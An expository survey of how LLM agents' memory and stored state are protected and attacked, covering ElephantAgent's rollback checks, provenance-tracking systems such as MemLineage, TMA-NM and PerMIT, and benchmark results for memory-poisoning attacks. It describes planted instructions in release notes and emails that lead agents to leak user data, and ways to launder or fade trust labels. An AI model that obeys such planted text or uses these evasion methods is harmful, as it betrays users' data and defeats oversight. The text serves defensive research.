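ElephantAgent, the protocol by Jin and colleagues, applies this approach to an agent's tool descriptions and memory, which they call its contextual state. They define contextual state continuity by comparing the real agent with an ideal one on a computer that nobody can tamper with. The ideal agent starts from the same approved state, *C*₀, and receives the same queries and approved edits in the same order. It also receives the same model outputs and tool results, so randomness doesn't affect the comparison. Its successive states are *C*₀, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on.

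The real agent has continuity if, after completing *t* queries, the state it receives for the next query always has the same digest as *C*ₜ. The software may refuse to proceed, but it may never give the agent any other state. Jin and colleagues call *C*ₜ the latest "faithfully evolved" state. The term refers to how the state was produced, so the state can still contain false claims. If the purchasing agent reads supplier C's brochure and saves the false claim that B now trades as C, the ideal agent saves it too, and continuity holds.

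Two components enforce the property. The Context Guard runs with the agent inside a TEE and controls what reaches the model. The State Continuity Module is a Nimble ledger on other machines, and it stores only digests. It offers two operations:

- **Commit(*ℓ*, *i*, *h*)** adds digest *h* as entry number *i* of the ledger labelled *ℓ*. It succeeds only if *i* is exactly one more than the last number, and it returns a signed receipt.
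- **Read-latest(*ℓ*, *n*)** returns the last number and digest, signed together with the caller's nonce *n*.

A counter alone would be enough to reject an old state, but Jin and colleagues keep the whole sequence of digests because an investigator who wants to return to an earlier state needs proof of what it was and where it belongs in the history.

### One query from start to finish

When the purchasing agent receives a query, the guard first checks the state:

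1. It reads the current tool descriptions and memory and computes their digest.
2. It looks up the ledger's label and the number of its last entry in its own sealed history.
3. It sends the ledger a new nonce and receives the signed latest entry.
4. It continues only if the signature and nonce are valid and the label, number and digest all match its own.

The guard keeps the checked text in the TEE's protected memory, so the host can't swap the file between the check and its use. The model then makes a plan and the agent calls its tools. Afterwards the guard records the new state:

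1. In a preview, it works out what the next state will be and computes its digest, without changing any file.
2. It seals a pending record that contains the next number, the new digest, and the actions and results that led to it.
3. It commits the digest to the ledger and verifies the receipt.
4. Only then does it change the local files.
5. It adds the receipt to its sealed history, saves a sealed copy of the full state if one is due, and deletes the pending record.

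The pending record prevents the lockout that a simple counter can cause. After a crash, the guard compares the record with the ledger's last entry. If the ledger hasn't advanced, the change never took effect and the guard discards it. If it has advanced to the digest in the record, the guard finishes changing the local files. It doesn't have to call the model again, because the record already contains what the model and the tools returned. The guard follows the same procedure if the network loses the ledger's reply.

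### An old file refused

Suppose that the manager approved the agent's starting state in March and that the agent has since handled only two queries, each of which added an entry to the supplier file. The ledger then contains three digests:

| Number | Date | Supplier file | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 March | Buy from A | *h*₀ |
| 1 | 10 June | Buy from A; A has lost its approval, buy from B | *h*₁ |
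| 2 | 24 June | As above, with consent needed above €5,000 | *h*₂ |

In July an attacker stops the agent and restores everything on its disk from a May backup, including the guard's sealed history. The history is genuine, so it decrypts. The guard reads the history's last entry, which is number 0, computes *h*₀ from the restored state, and sends the ledger a new nonce *n*. The ledger returns (*ℓ*, 2, *h*₂, *n*) with a valid signature. Since 0 is not 2 and *h*₀ is not *h*₂, the guard stops before sending anything to the model.

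Other versions of the attack also fail. If the attacker restores only the supplier file and leaves the guard's history alone, the numbers match but the digests don't. If the attacker replays the ledger's reply from May, the nonce is wrong. The attacker also can't make the old state current by adding *h*₀ as entry 3, because the ledger accepts an entry only from someone who knows its label, a random 128-bit number that the guard shares with nobody else.

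A fork takes more effort. The attacker copies the sealed files and starts two guards, both of which begin at entry 2. Each guard tries to commit its own entry 3, but the ledger accepts only the first to arrive. The other guard fails at its next check, so the two histories can't continue side by side.

Jin and colleagues attacked their own mechanism in 14 ways, ten times each. They edited memory files, impersonated the ledger, crashed the guard after a commit and restored old copies of its history. None of the 140 attempts succeeded.

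### Editing a protected file by hand

If the manager lowers the limit in entry 3 of the supplier file from €5,000 to €3,000, the digest will no longer match the ledger, and the next query will fail without her approval.

To approve the edit, she confirms the file's name and its exact text before and after the change. The guard checks that the file now contains the new text and stores the approval. At the next query, it restores the old text in a temporary copy and compares that copy's digest with the one in the ledger. A match shows that her edit is the only difference. The guard then gives the agent the new text and commits the edit together with the query's results.

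If an intruder has also changed another protected file, the temporary copy doesn't match and the guard stops. Reusing an old approval also fails unless the file still has the starting text named in the approval. However, the protocol would accept a harmful edit that the manager confirmed without reading, and a team that changes its instruction files many times a day may come to confirm edits by habit.

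### What the proof assumes

Jin and colleagues prove that ElephantAgent provides continuity if five assumptions hold:

1. The ledger works as specified, so that its numbers have no gaps and only attested copies of its software hold the signing key.
2. Nobody can forge the ledger's signatures.
3. Nobody can find two different states with the same digest.
4. The guard runs correctly inside its TEE, and nothing reaches the agent without passing through it.
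5. The guard has verified by attestation that it is connected to the real ledger, nobody can alter their messages, and the ledger accepts entries only from that guard.

The proof proceeds one query at a time. The real and ideal agents start from the same approved state. If they agree after *t* queries, the last digest in the ledger is the digest of *C*ₜ. The guard accepts only a state with this digest, and by the third assumption that state must be *C*ₜ. Both agents then apply the same actions to it and reach *C*ₜ₊₁. If the guard stops instead, the state does not advance.

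Assumptions 2 and 3 are standard in cryptography. Assumption 4 is harder to establish because it concerns a large program with many ways to send text to a model. The team added ElephantAgent to DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents, and had to read the harness's source code to find those paths. One path let the harness reload AGENTS.md automatically whenever the agent touched a project file. Another left a gap between inspecting a request and sending it. In four controlled tests, a tool altered during that gap was sent unchecked every time, until the team added a final check immediately before sending.

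The proof covers the protocol but not the guard's code, which is about 12,000 lines long. It is also a written argument, whereas software checked the proofs of Memoir's design (Parno and colleagues) and Nimble's core protocol (Angel and colleagues). In the experiments, the team loaded the secret keys from local storage, but they recommend that a real deployment use a key service that releases keys only to attested software.

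### What the check costs

The team compared the protected agent with the original on five programming tasks, with ten trials per task. In each trial, the agent edited and tested code, and then a new session resumed the work, which forced the guard to check the saved state. Both versions completed all 50 trials. Because a model's response time varies from run to run, the adjusted figures assume the same model time for both versions.

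| Task | Original | Protected | Time added outside the model | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a word count | 8.5 s | 9.2 s | 0.6 s | 1.07 |
| Add a median function | 10.1 s | 10.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.06 |
| Add a temperature conversion | 9.7 s | 10.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.06 |
| Repair a pricing library | 17.1 s | 17.7 s | 0.8 s | 1.05 |
| Extend a query engine | 54.0 s | 55.9 s | 1.0 s | 1.02 |

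The ratio falls on harder tasks because the model's running time grows much faster than the guard's. Most of the added time went on encoding and hashing the state and writing sealed records. Exchanges with the ledger took only about 60 milliseconds per trial, but all the machines were in one data centre, and exchanges with a more distant ledger would take longer. The guard also takes about 1.6 seconds to attest the ledger when first deployed.

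The states in these tasks were only 61 to 479 kilobytes. In a separate test with larger states, a step with the guard took 45 milliseconds at 733 kilobytes and 97 milliseconds at 2,911 kilobytes, while the original stayed at 22 or 23 milliseconds. The time rises because the guard hashes the entire state at each step. If it kept rising at the same rate, 100 megabytes of memory would add more than two seconds to every step. Jin and colleagues suggest a hash chain over the transcript, so that the guard would process only what is new, but they have not reported results for that version.

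### Going back on purpose

Rollback is also a normal way to repair a system. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues object in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) that earlier protections treated every rollback as an attack, which prevented operators from undoing file corruption or a bad configuration. Their system, Rebound, permits rollbacks that a policy authorises and records them in a tamper-evident log.

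ElephantAgent allows deliberate rollback so that a user can recover from harmful text that entered through the agent's normal work. In the team's test, an agent had to read a software package's release notes before reporting on some code. The attacker controlled the notes and added a request that the agent include its current work, word for word, in its next message to the attacker's service. Every step followed the normal procedure, so the guard committed the state containing this request. Recovery then proceeded as follows:

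1. The guard verified each of the session's five records and released them to an auditor, in this case the language model GPT-6 Astra.
2. The auditor looked for retrieved text that contained instructions at odds with the user's, and named the first step at which it appeared.
3. The guard chose the latest saved state before that step and checked its digest against the ledger's receipt.
4. It closed the old ledger with a final entry that no state can match, so that nobody could resume the contaminated session.
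5. It restored the saved state and made its digest the first entry of a new ledger.

The auditor correctly named step 3 in all ten trials, and all ten recoveries restored the clean state from step 2. The auditor raised no alarms in ten sessions without an attack. Excluding the auditor's reading time, recovery took a median of 1.8 seconds, most of it spent attesting the ledger again.

These trials show that the mechanism restores the correct state once somebody has found the right step. They are weaker evidence that an auditor will find that step, because each history had only five steps and contained the same explicit request, and the auditor knew what kind of text to look for. An agent in daily use may have thousands of steps, and a false business fact, such as the claim about supplier B's new name, contains no suspicious instruction. The auditor also has to read the attacker's text, which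 might be written to mislead it. Recovery also can't retrieve anything the agent has already sent.

### Objections

The check gives an attacker an easy way to stop the agent, by blocking its connection to the ledger or changing one byte of a protected file. Jin and colleagues accept this risk, which most earlier systems for state continuity also carried, because they have in mind agents whose mistakes are serious and irreversible. A company would probably prefer a day without orders to a large payment to the wrong supplier, but the user of a note-taking assistant might rather risk a mistake than lose the assistant for a day. Accidental failures can also stop agents. In the experiments, three of the ledger's five copies ran on one machine, so losing that machine would have left no majority and stopped every agent that used the ledger.

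Stopping also gives an attacker an opening at the restart. An attacker who can't alter the guard's sealed history can still delete it, along with the ledger's label. The user must then approve the local files as a new starting point. If the attacker has left the May version of the supplier file in place, the agent could use supplier A unless the manager remembers that the file is out of date. A company could reduce this risk by also keeping the label and the latest digest somewhere else.

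Another objection is that continuity of memory doesn't guarantee that an action happens only once. The agent calls its tools before the guard commits the new state. If the machine crashes after the agent has ordered 200 valves but before the commit, the agent's memory has no record of the order, and when the manager repeats the request, the agent orders 200 more. Two guards started from the same copied files could also both place an order before the ledger rejected one of them. The usual solution is for the agent to attach a unique number to each order so that the supplier can ignore duplicates, but this works only with tools that support such numbers.

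Recovery discards everything recorded after the chosen state, including genuine entries. If the agent read the brochure on 20 June and the company noticed the false entry in July, returning to the 19 June state would also remove the manager's 24 June rule about orders above €5,000. She could add it again, but only if somebody compared the old history with the restored state and saw that it was missing. The longer a false entry goes unnoticed, the more genuine work the company loses by going back, which is why Jin and colleagues recommend regular audits.

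## The case for tracing where a memory came from

Every check described so far accepts the note that the purchasing agent writes after reading supplier C's brochure. The agent signed the note, the log contains it, approved software stored it, and it is in the latest version of the file. Advocates of tracing origins conclude that keeping the bytes unaltered is the wrong goal, because a safeguard that preserves a planted instruction only makes it last longer. They argue that a memory should influence an action only as far as its sources can be trusted.

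Summarising causes most of the trouble because it can attribute a stranger's words to the user. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a workflow, which the agent's memory later records as the user's own. They prompted small open models to write memories from tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a test suite for planted instructions, without asking the models to track sources. In 95.8 to 100 per cent of the attack cases, the memory presented outside text as the user's history or gave it similar authority.

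*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checking the wording of a retrieved memory cannot recover a source that an earlier step discarded. The software therefore has to record the source when it writes the memory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, already recommends this for every memory write, according to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a paper on coding agents that condense long transcripts.

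### Trust labels that follow the data

The underlying method is information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. Software attaches a trust label to each piece of data, and anything it computes from several inputs takes the label of the least trusted one. Only an explicit step by someone with the right authority can raise a label. Xu and colleagues apply the rule to each claim *q* in a memory *m*:

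auth(*q*, *m*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

Here *o* is anything the agent observed, such as a message or a web page. If the claim about supplier B's new name rests on both the brochure and a genuine invoice, it has only the brochure's authority. In their system, that authority is enough to look something up, but a purchase requires the user's recorded confirmation.

The rule is hard to apply to a language model, because any part of its output may depend on any part of its context. One cautious solution is to label whole sessions. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test suite for attacks on the memory of email assistants, includes a policy that marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads incoming email or retrieves an untrusted memory. Memories from that session become untrusted too, and the agent can't send email for the rest of the session. This provably works because a planted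 message makes its session untrusted, the resulting memory inherits the label, and retrieving that memory in a later session blocks sending.

The policy also blocks much ordinary work. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents under it scored near zero on a usefulness measure that collapses if an agent loses any one ability. The paper also reports that the proof was sound but the benchmark's code didn't follow it. The code's email search marked the session as untrusted in one place, while the check on outgoing mail looked in another.

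Labels also have to persist across sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which saves its labels when a session ends and reloads them in the next. Ouyang and Hou object that someone who can write to the store could change those labels, so MemLineage puts the trust label inside each signed record.

### MemLineage's graph of influence

MemLineage treats memory as a graph, with an arrow to each entry from every parent listed in its signed record. Each arrow carries the parent's influence weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to score it:

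| Method | How it scores a parent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 if the agent had retrieved it or received it from a tool, otherwise 0 | Treats text that the agent ignored as an influence |
| LmSelfEval | A second language model estimates its influence | Needs an extra model call for each write, and the text may manipulate the judge |
| AttnAttr | Adds up the model's attention to it, an internal measure of how the model draws on earlier text | Needs access to the model's internals |

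To protect the judge in LmSelfEval, the software passes it each parent as quoted data, tells it that this data contains no instructions, and limits the length and number of parents. The team left tests of AttnAttr for later work.

A new entry *c* takes the worst label among the parents whose influence exceeds a threshold *τ*:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

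Labels range from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). Suppose the note about supplier C draws on the brochure (label 3, weight 0.9) and the manager's June entry (label 0, weight 0.6). Both weights exceed the threshold of 0.30, so both parents count and the note gets label 3. Raising the threshold makes the rule more lenient, because fewer parents count.

The main theorem, Untrusted-Path Persistence, concerns chains of summaries. If *p*₀ → *p*₁ → … → *p*ₖ is a path in which every weight exceeds *τ*, and trust(*p*₀) ≥ 2, then trust(*p*ₖ) ≥ 2. Since *p*₀ counts as a parent of *p*₁, the maximum for *p*₁ is at least 2, and the same argument applies to each later step in the path. Mixing in trusted parents doesn't help an attacker, because adding parents cannot lower the maximum. But the theorem relies on the recorded weights, so it no longer applies to a path if the judge underestimates a parent's influence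 and records a weight that doesn't exceed *τ*.

### How a label disappears

Ouyang and Hou tested this weakness with a scripted judge that becomes less confident at each summary. The weight at step *k* is 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1):

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| External label with *τ* = 0.30 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |

With a threshold of 0.30, the label narrowly survives the fourth step and disappears at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou state that a system allowing five steps needs a threshold of at most 0.10. By the arithmetic, any threshold below 0.216 would work. Their limit is lower because they tested only 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00, and 0.10 was the highest of these that kept the label for five steps.

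A test with only one summary would have suggested that any threshold below 0.90 was safe, so operators need to test chains as long as those their agents will produce. They also need to measure their own judge's confidence, because the weights here came from a formula and a real judge's confidence could fall faster, more slowly or erratically.

When no parent exceeds the threshold, the rule labels the entry as trusted. At step five, a note that began as a web page therefore becomes as trusted as the manager's own words. Ouyang and Hou chose this default so that the software wouldn't assume an untrusted source without evidence, but they acknowledge that it is the most permissive outcome for the gate that controls actions. An attacker can exploit it in several ways:

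- The agent writes a summary without recording the outside text as a parent.
- Trusted text dilutes the outside text's influence, for example to 0.20 when the threshold is 0.30.
- The claim passes through enough summaries for its weight to fade.

All three attacks worked against the default settings. A fail-closed mode stopped them. It refuses sensitive actions that rest on a memory with no parents, counts every parent with a weight above zero, and lowers the threshold for repeated summaries. The first rule can also block legitimate actions. The manager's own June entry has no parents, so the agent couldn't order from supplier B until she confirmed the instruction again or the software linked it to a trusted source.

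### The gate on sensitive actions

MemLineage lets the model read untrusted memories and restricts what they can cause. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, the gate finds the memories that the action's arguments mention and takes their worst label. It also applies a rule for each argument. A payment rule might let a trusted bill or the user's current request determine the recipient, but not a web page. The gate then does one of five things:

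- **Allow** the action if no untrusted memory supports it.
- **Deny** it.
- **Ask the user** to decide.
- **Strip and retry**, by removing the untrusted text from the prompt and asking the model again.
- **Repair and retry**, by replacing only the unauthorised argument with a value from a trusted source.

Suppose the agent tries to order 200 valves from supplier C because of the brochure. The gate rejects C, uses supplier B from the manager's June entry instead, keeps the quantity, and records both the rejected source and the one it used. If no trusted entry lists a supplier, the gate denies the order.

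In a test with six combinations of banking task and attack, repair completed five of the user's tasks and averaged 0.33 denied calls per combination. Strip and retry completed four and averaged 5.17 denied calls, because the model often tried the same planted instruction again. The benchmark supplied the gate with labels for which values came from trusted sources. A real company would have to label them itself, for example by connecting the gate to its invoices. Repair also relies on the trusted entries being current. If an attacker has restored the supplier file from May, the only trusted supplier is A, and the gate would change the order to A.

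### TMA-NM: authority fixed by origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that a better judge wouldn't solve the problem. It calls a safeguard malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority by transforming it, and names three ways this can happen. The agent can summarise planted text in its own words. A trusted tool can repeat it, as when the agent sends the brochure to a translation service and receives the claim back as the service's output. Or the attacker can plant the same claim in several places to imitate agreement.

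His system, TMA-NM, assigns authority according to the channel through which text arrives. Text from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform it, and outside text has no authority to act. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted, and so does a tool's output if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted. When the agent proposes an important action, the software checks the value that matters most, such as the payee:

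1. If no untrusted memory supports the value, the action goes ahead.
2. If one does, at least two independent trusted sources must also support the value.
3. Otherwise the user must authorise the action. Her authorisation works once and covers the tool, the value, the amount and the time.
4. Without that authorisation, the software refuses.

An order to supplier C could therefore go ahead if the company's supplier register and a separate confirmation from the bank both supported it. Two services from the same vendor would count as one source.

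Louck modelled this design in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that software can check them exhaustively. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two sources. The checker found an attack on every rule that based its decision on a memory's wording or derivation links. It also found an attack when the software did not fix a memory's origin at the time of writing. It found none on TMA-NM in all 3,270 reachable states, and confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The argument that this extends to any number of memories and sessions is written by hand.

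Louck built his own version of a lineage rule and tested it with three models. When the rule failed closed, refusing memories of uncertain origin, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78 per cent to zero. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and the rule blocked every legitimate action whose origin was uncertain.

TMA-NM has a similar difficulty because it still has to know which text a new note or argument came from. Louck concedes that an agent might assemble a harmful value in its context from several fragments without the software detecting it. A trusted tool may also have absorbed the attacker's text earlier, so nothing in the current request looks suspicious. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested this case on a memory system that ranks sources by trust, and the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed every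 time when the experiment carried the original source's low ranking through the tool, but the paper leaves a working method for this to future work.

### PerMIT: handles in place of text

PerMIT avoids the problem of measuring influence by keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts. A protected model plans and calls tools. A separate reader model searches untrusted memory but has no tools. In place of untrusted text, the protected model receives an opaque handle, a reference such as *h*₃ that reveals nothing about the contents. It works with memory through seven operations:

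| Operation | What it does | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Stores a note that the model composed | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Looks up an entry | The text if trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the reader summarise untrusted memory | A handle to a summary that stays untrusted |
| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
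| Confirm | Requests approval of exact text for one purpose | The decision and, if approved, access to a readable copy |
| Evict | Deletes an entry | An acknowledgement |

Suppose the agent has saved supplier C's brochure, and the manager asks it to order valves from supplier B under B's current trading name. The protected model calls Fill to look for the name and receives *h*₃. It would receive the same handle if the search had found nothing, so an attacker can't send it signals by making searches succeed or fail. The model then proposes an order with *h*₃ as the supplier. The confirmation gate shows the manager the exact text behind the handle, "C", with its source and her original request. If she refuses, the order stops. If she accepts, PerMIT makes a new trusted copy of "C" for use with the ordering tool and leaves the original untrusted.

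A language model can make this decision instead of her or alongside her. Either way, having the protected model type the name itself doesn't bypass the gate, because a sensitive tool accepts typed text only if it exactly matches something the user typed or approved for that tool.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The first, Action Integrity, covers sensitive tools. For every argument *v* that reaches a sensitive tool *t*,

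*v* ∈ Typed ∪ Approved(*t*)

Typed is the set of values the user has typed. Approved(*t*) contains the exact values the same user has approved for tool *t*, at or before the call. The property holds however long the agent runs and whatever the protected model and the reader do. The proof shows that it holds at the start and that no permitted operation can break it.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂. They start with the same trusted memory and history, and have the same typed inputs, random choices and order of events, but their untrusted text may differ completely:

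DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) ⟹ Beh(*ρ*₁) = Beh(*ρ*₂)

DT is the display transcript, a record of everything the gate showed and every decision about it. Beh is the protected model's behaviour, including its tool calls and replies. If the transcripts match, the model receives the same information at every step and so makes the same choices. Planted text can therefore influence the agent only by changing what the gate displays or what the person or model at the gate decides.

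Both theorems assume that the software labels text by its true source, never alters stored entries, and displays exactly what it will release. Action Integrity also assumes that each approval is deliberate, meaning that whoever approves "C" for the ordering tool intends to permit it. A careless manager or a language model that misjudges the request violates this assumption. Reasoning Integrity requires a complete record of decisions but doesn't require the decisions to be good. Neither theorem covers leaks through timing or a compromised computer, and the Lean proofs concern a model of the single-user system, not the deployed program.

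The three systems differ mainly in what the acting model may read and in how an untrusted value can become usable:

| | MemLineage | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | Scored influence of earlier entries | Channel through which text arrived | Typing or approval by the user |
| Can the acting model read untrusted text? | Yes, with a label | Yes | Only after approval |
| Output from a trusted tool | Partly trusted | Trusted if its inputs were | Untrusted |
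| How an untrusted value can reach a sensitive tool | User's decision, if the operator allows it | Two independent sources or one single-use approval | Reusable approval for that value and tool |

TMA-NM lets a false claim affect the agent's answers as long as the claim doesn't cause an important action. PerMIT also keeps the claim out of the agent's reasoning unless somebody approves it.

### Adding up confirmations

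PerMIT also lets users share memories. When a user approves an entry for a tool, the approval counts as a signed endorsement, and each identity can endorse an entry only once. After *N* endorsements, PerMIT promotes the entry, and other users can use it without approving it themselves. A valid rejection stops the promotion and sends the entry to a panel of the next *k* eligible users who need it. If *m* of them accept the entry, it can continue towards promotion. If enough reject it, PerMIT removes it from the shared memory.

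A poisoned entry can therefore succeed in two ways. Either every honest reviewer in the ordinary process misses it, or somebody rejects it and the panel wrongly clears it. Suppose an attacker controls *f* identities, *s* of which can sit on the panel, and an honest reviewer detects poison with probability at least *q*. Then for each attempt

P(promotion) ≤ (1 − *q*)^(*N*−*f*) + P(at least *m* − *s* of *k* − *s* honest panel members accept)

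Jiang and colleagues calculate this for *q* = 0.6, *N* = 10, *f* = 2, *k* = 31, *m* = 20 and *s* = 1. The first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07 per cent. The panel contributes about 0.83 per cent, for a total just under 0.9 per cent. Requiring more endorsements would barely reduce the risk, because most of it comes from the panel, but better reviewers would reduce both terms.

The 60 per cent detection rate is an assumption. It has to hold even for the weakest reviewers an attacker can target, and even after other reviewers have missed the same text. Reviewers who all rely on the same language model may miss the same poisoned text, so the team recommends drawing them from different models and groups of users. An attacker can also submit many reworded versions, each of which counts as a new entry. PerMIT limits how many entries an identity may submit, but the total risk still grows with the number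 of attempts.

In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing cut each user's required approvals by an average of 2.36, or 38 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under specified conditions on demand and attackers, the risk of promoting poison falls as a community grows while the work per user doesn't rise.

### Blocked work, tired users and mistaken approvals

One objection to tracing is that useful facts often come from untrusted sources. In a demonstration in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, a correct update came from a low-trust source, and the protected assistant gave the wrong answer where an unprotected one was right. Ouyang and Hou reply that a gate can judge each of an action's arguments separately. They tested 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that treated the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13, while MemLineage's gate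 allowed nine, some after repair. The gate also allowed all four of their harmless workflows. However, a script stood in for the judge in these tests, and a real judge might block more.

PerMIT's results depend on which model checks the requests. When the acting model checked its own, it wrongly rejected 3 to 14 per cent of harmless requests, depending on the model. Two small Qwen models wrongly rejected 5 to 34 per cent. When one of these checked requests for the agent based on Kimi-K2.5, the agent's score on the team's main measure of usefulness fell from 89.7 to 50.3. Filtering shared memory may also reduce performance. On telecoms support tasks, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 without shared knowledge, 0.80 with PerMIT's approved entries and 0.88 with unfiltered ones. The unfiltered collection was also larger, with 71 entries against 48, so the comparison doesn't isolate the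 effect of the filter.

People may also stop reading requests if they come too often. Across three models, PerMIT's gate received between 98 and 125 requests in 120 harmless checks, or about one per check. Jiang and colleagues reply that users can reuse their own approvals and benefit from other people's. However, a user who keeps rejecting a value may face the same request repeatedly, and the design sets no limit on this. The gate can also present many values as one batch, which the user must accept or reject as a whole. Jiang and colleagues concede that people may not read everything on the screen and recommend small batches, but they did not measure human effort. Louck says TMA-NM interrupts the user only when an untrusted value lacks enough independent support, but he has no figures for how often this would happen in practice.

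A mistaken approval does more damage when it can be reused. If the manager approves "C" for the ordering tool once, PerMIT lets the agent order from C again without asking. If she approves an email address for one message and a confidential price list for another, the agent could then send the list to that address without asking her. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems permit such combinations. They suggest having someone review related memories together, but have not tested this. The log would at least show which approval made the action possible. TMA-NM's single-use authorisations prevent this reuse but cause more interruptions. Xu and colleagues' threat model excludes users who are tricked into giving a genuine confirmation.

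An attacker may also bypass the labels by influencing which records the agent finds. As *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) points out, these defences check only the records that the agent reads. If planted notes push the manager's June entry out of the search results, her outdated March instruction still passes the gate because its origin is trusted.

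## Which attacks each safeguard stops in tests

A company's first spending priority should depend on where it expects harm to come from. Tracing where memories came from matters most if the danger is text that the agent reads, while logs and freshness checks matter more if the danger is whoever controls the storage. None of these helps much if the main problem is that the agent summarises badly. Researchers have studied all three dangers, but very unevenly. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal.

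### Attacks through what the agent reads

The earliest attacks needed more access than most outsiders have. AgentPoison (2024) requires direct write access to the agent's memory or knowledge base, where the attacker plants records that the agent retrieves when a question contains a chosen phrase. MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), lets an ordinary user plant records just by asking the agent questions. These records later mislead the agent when it serves someone else. The paper's proposed remedies include memory isolation and strong user authentication. MemoryGraft, also from 2025, plants false records of the agent's past experience.

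*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited the attacker to a single message. The message contains text about a topic, so that later searches on that topic find it, and a string tuned to make the model give a fixed reply. The team filled the memory system MemoryOS with synthetic conversations on 19 subjects, planted one record, and then asked roughly 50 questions on the target subject. They repeated this with ten random seeds, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

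The search returned the planted record for only 46.5 per cent of questions. When it did, the model gave the attacker's reply 76.6 per cent of the time, so the attack succeeded for 35.6 per cent of questions overall. On a second memory system, MemGPT, the overall success rate was 18.1 per cent. The search also returned the record less often as the memory grew. In finance, it returned the record for 52.4 per cent of first questions after the attack, but for only 30.2 per cent of the first 50.

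The attacker also needs the model's weights to tune the string. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 3- and 14-billion versions, but tuning on two sizes together raised success on them to 36.8 and 64.2 per cent of retrieved cases. Tian and colleagues designed the attack for systems that store conversations word for word, and left for future work systems that rewrite text before storing it.

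*Trojan Hippo Bench* is the stronger evidence for current products, because it tests commercial models and the attacker controls only an incoming email. The agent reads the email and saves an instruction from it. After 100 unrelated sessions, the user mentions something private about money, health, law, tax or identity. The attack succeeds if the agent then emails all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker. The researchers use an automated search to refine the planted email separately for each combination of memory type and safeguard, then test the best version on new cases. Each figure below comes from 60 runs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5-mini second.

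| Safeguard | List of saved facts | Mem0, which extracts facts | Search over past text | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| Store nothing after reading email | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | Not applicable |
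| Block sending in untrusted sessions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Small differences between these figures mean little. When the team shuffled the order of the harmless sessions in 20 further trials, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for search over past text and 33 for recent history. The large drops are more convincing, but the safeguards behind them can also block useful memories. Storing only the user's messages cut Gemini's recall of its own earlier suggestions from 95 to 25 per cent when it searched past text.

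Deployed products have had the same weakness. *Trojan Hippo Bench* cites security researchers who extracted users' data through the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini, and a 2025 finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that planted text can establish lasting behaviour in an agent's memory. Most of these demonstrations were proofs of concept that drew brief attention before the vendors fixed the flaws. They show that real products were vulnerable, but they aren't confirmed thefts from real users.

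### Attacks on stored state

An attacker on the storage side first has to break in or already be an insider. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Patlan and colleagues of ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. In that study, tampering with conversation history stored outside the agent led to unauthorised financial actions, because the agent treated its history as a true record of what its users had asked.

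Such access can arise when storage is exposed. In a confirmed incident in January 2025, the security company Wiz reported an exposed database at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that leaked sensitive information including chat histories. Jin and colleagues cite this leak as an example of exposed storage, but it is not known to have involved anyone altering an agent's memory.

Once the attacker has access, the model itself does little to stop the attack. Jin and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without added protection, resisted half of the attacks that hid instructions in a tool description. It resisted none of the rollbacks, because a restored file contains only instructions that were once genuine. Attacks on storage are therefore harder to start than attacks through email, but improving the model's behavior is less likely to stop them.

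### Mistakes without an attacker

The evidence on faulty summaries is the weakest of the three. Lin and colleagues describe notes that overstate what a user said. Xu and colleagues found that small models nearly always gave planted text the user's authority when they wrote memories from it. This is a summarising error, but the test cases began with an attack. A company can't tell from either result how often ordinary summaries lead to harmful actions.

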